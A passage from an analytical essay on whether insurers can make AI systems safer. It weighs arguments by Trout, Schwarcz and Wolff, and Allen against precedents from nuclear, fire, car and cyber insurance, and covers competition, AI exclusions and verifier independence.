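| Full cover, at a price that reflects the safeguard | $5 million | Yes |

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to ignore the safeguard, but Trout thinks the right rules could lead them to check it. The company wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily, because the premium would exceed $10 million and it has only $500,000 a year at stake. Trout therefore wants governments to require the few companies building the most advanced models to carry cover for specific catastrophes, with limits of $2 billion or more.

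He expects much less from insurance against small, frequent failures that harm a company's own customers, because those customers can already take their business elsewhere. In the pollution research he cites, insurance seems to have reduced rare disasters such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it did little about frequent minor pollution and sometimes made it worse. So he and Schwarcz and Wolff may not disagree much about the furniture shop's refund mistakes.

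Trout works for AIUC, but says he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it.

### Trout's replies

Trout (2026) replies to the sceptics in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the lack of loss data is a distraction, because insurers can stress-test a live AI system cheaply, which they can't do with a nuclear power plant. This is a good reply about failure rates, but tests don't show how many failures become claims. Whether testing is cheap also depends on the size of the premium, since the department store's testing programme would cost more than the furniture shop's entire premium. His reply doesn't address competition either, and many cyber insurers chose not to inspect more customers even though they could have.

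Trout also argues that crude prices can restrain risky activity even if they don't reward care. The furniture shop's premium of $14,400 for 240,000 conversations comes to 6 cents each. If the insurer charged by the conversation, the shop would stop using the agent for conversations worth less than that. But a shop that repaired its agent would pay the same 6 cents as one that didn't, so the argument doesn't support safety discounts. It also requires the insurer to measure use, because a premium based on revenue stays the same whether the agent handles 1,000 conversations or 240,000.

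An insurer that can't work out how large a discount a safeguard deserves can still require it, as many cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. It then has to check that customers comply. In 2022, Travelers sued to rescind a cyber policy after the policyholder, International Control Services, suffered a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication when it applied.

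Trout's preferred solution is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Suppose five AI developers formed one, and $10 million of safety research would cut each developer's expected claims by $4 million. No developer would fund the research alone, but the mutual would, because its members would save $20 million in total. Trout says nearly all the prominent cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals.

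However, famous successes are a biased sample, and careful firms may be more likely to form mutuals. A mutual could also protect its members from liability instead of protecting the public. Where courts judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry, an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit claims by keeping standards low. This is one reason Trout favours strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove carelessness.

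### Nuclear inspections

Nuclear insurance is the best precedent for a safety discount backed by inspections. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint venture with a monopoly on some compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and can add surcharges to the base premium depending on what it finds.

According to Trout, the inspectors' ratings partly match the federal regulator's reports and a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. So the premium reflects safety, but nobody has yet shown that an AI certificate does. This doesn't show that the premium made the plants safer. Serious safety incidents have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but the regulator and the industry's own safety body were also working to reduce them.

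Even a large percentage surcharge may matter little to a power plant. With a hypothetical premium of $1 million and a surcharge of 40%, a poor rating would cost the plant $400,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor earns more than twice that in a day at $40 per megawatt-hour. Researchers could check whether plants' inspection records improved when insurers increased the surcharge for poor ratings. Sorting would be less of a problem than usual, because plants can't opt out of compulsory cover.

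Trout also notes that nuclear premiums implied about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, which proved much more accurate than a government estimate of one per 20,000 reactor-years. This is evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster with very little data, but not that they can prevent one.

### Fire and building codes

Fire insurers founded the US National Fire Protection Association in 1896. It writes model safety codes, which state and local governments usually turn into law. Insurers then grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and factor the grades into premiums. In a report for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen describes this system as an example of insurers acting as regulators.

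A building code can prevent fires without any discount, because builders have to obey it whatever the owner pays for insurance. The discount helps only if it leads to stricter enforcement. Suppose a better grade would save a town's 10,000 households $30 each per year, or $300,000 in total. The council would have to pay for the extra inspectors, but the households would keep the savings. No household could improve the grade alone, and few would campaign to save $30 a year.

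Researchers could measure the discount's effect by comparing enforcement and fire damage between towns where a better grade saves residents a lot of money and similar towns where it saves them little. Allen cites no such comparison. Trout's example of car insurers, who funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags, doesn't isolate the effect of discounts either. Deaths per mile fell by 90% over the 20th century, but crash ratings and airbags could have saved lives even if no insurer had offered a discount.

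### How competition erodes checking

Cyber insurance began with more checking than it later had. Mauro and Grossman (2025), in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience through Insurance*, describe a 1997 policy from the insurer AIG that cost $2,500 a year, or $1,875 if the customer's website had passed an outside security audit. They link the later move to light questionnaires to soft markets, when insurers compete hard for customers. (The cyber insurer Coalition funded their work.)

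Competition doesn't necessarily drive out checks that are worth their cost. With tests and repairs, the department store's insurer needs $111,000 a year to cover $90,000 in claims and $21,000 in testing. The repairs cost the store another $20,000 after its own savings, for a total of $131,000. Without tests or repairs, expected claims are $150,000. If insurers price at cost, the store therefore saves $19,000 by choosing the one that tests.

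That advantage disappears if a rival sells below cost. Trout says insurers entering a new market may do this to win customers and collect data. If one offers cover for $125,000 without testing the store, the store will take it. The store might also accept a worse deal to avoid having testers pose as its customers for a year.

A rival can also benefit from tests another insurer paid for. Once the store has passed, the rival can offer it cover for $105,000 without testing, expecting $90,000 in claims. The first insurer can't match that price without losing money. Since nobody is retesting, the store can then save $20,000 a year by dropping the repairs. If every insurer expects this, none wants to test first.

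The same problem discourages insurers from developing better tests. If an insurer with a tenth of the market spends $5 million on a test that cuts the whole industry's claims by $20 million, the insurer saves only $2 million. Trout and colleagues therefore propose that insurers jointly fund a research body, as US car insurers did for crash tests. Trout cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses, though a monopoly could also charge customers more.

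### Policies that exclude AI

An insurer has no reason to check a risk that it doesn't cover. Standard wording that lets US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI losses, according to reporting in The Information that Allen cites. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI. Insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own.

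*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found a small market for explicit AI cover, alongside many older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. The study draws mainly on public materials, so it doesn't show which claims insurers would pay.

If the furniture shop's policy doesn't mention AI, its insurer may have to pay for the agent's mistakes without knowing that the shop has an agent. If the policy excludes AI, the insurer gains nothing by testing the agent. The shop then pays for the agent's mistakes itself, which removes the moral hazard and gives it a reason to be careful. But that reason is weak for a company with $50 million in assets that could do $1 billion of harm.

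AI exclusions may be temporary. Cyber insurers first excluded attacks from ordinary policies and later sold separate cover, and the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect AI insurance to develop the same way. An insurer that sells separate AI cover has a reason to check customers' safety measures. But CSIS puts the current limits on such policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer, so an insurer has little reason to look for ways to prevent a $1 billion loss.

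### Allen's proposals

Allen largely accepts Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurance, but he thinks the insurance failed to improve security because insurers had no good way to verify what customers did. He wants governments to help develop a way to verify this for AI.

| Proposal | Likely effect on checking |
|---|---|
| A national database of AI incidents, with compulsory reports of severe ones | Shows insurers what to check, but gives them no new reason to do it |
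| A working group of regulators to review exclusions and make insurers declare whether each policy covers AI | Gives insurers that knowingly cover AI a reason to check |
| Federal money for catastrophic losses, above layers that insurers and AI companies fund | Preserves the reason to check if those layers are large |
| Licensed private bodies that verify AI systems | Spreads the cost of testing, if the verifiers are strict |

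The fourth proposal is the riskiest. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, funded the report. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that AI developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Allen replies that the verifiers would need a public licence and that state bills would ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they verify. Neither rule would change who chooses and pays the verifiers, and the Gujarat experiment suggests this matters.

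A bill in Ohio would also make verified companies harder to sue. An insurer could then have fewer claims from verified customers even if their AI systems were no safer, and could profitably give them a discount that didn't reduce harm. Allen suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage lower premiums for verified systems. Pennsylvania's discount for certified safety committees shows the risk of doing this, because participants' claims don't justify the discount.

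### What data would settle the dispute

Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout and Allen all want more reporting of AI incidents. People disagree on this subject partly over values, such as whether private insurers should set safety rules for the public, or how much harm would justify slowing the use of AI. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts that nobody has collected.

Researchers could easily test whether insurers reward safety. With the insurers' permission, they could send underwriters two applications that differed only in the agent's test results, and compare the quotes. If an agent that fails 3% of the time costs the same to insure as one that fails 1%, Schwarcz and Wolff are right about pricing. Researchers could also use insurers' records to study whether competition makes insurers check less, by looking at how often they tested customers as prices rose and fell, and how many customers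 left for a rival afterwards.

The exclusions offer another test, because states' decisions on them have varied widely. Researchers could compare AI failures at similar local businesses in states that did and didn't approve exclusions. They would need to count failures from incident reports or customer complaints, because an exclusion removes insurance claims whether or not the agents become safer.
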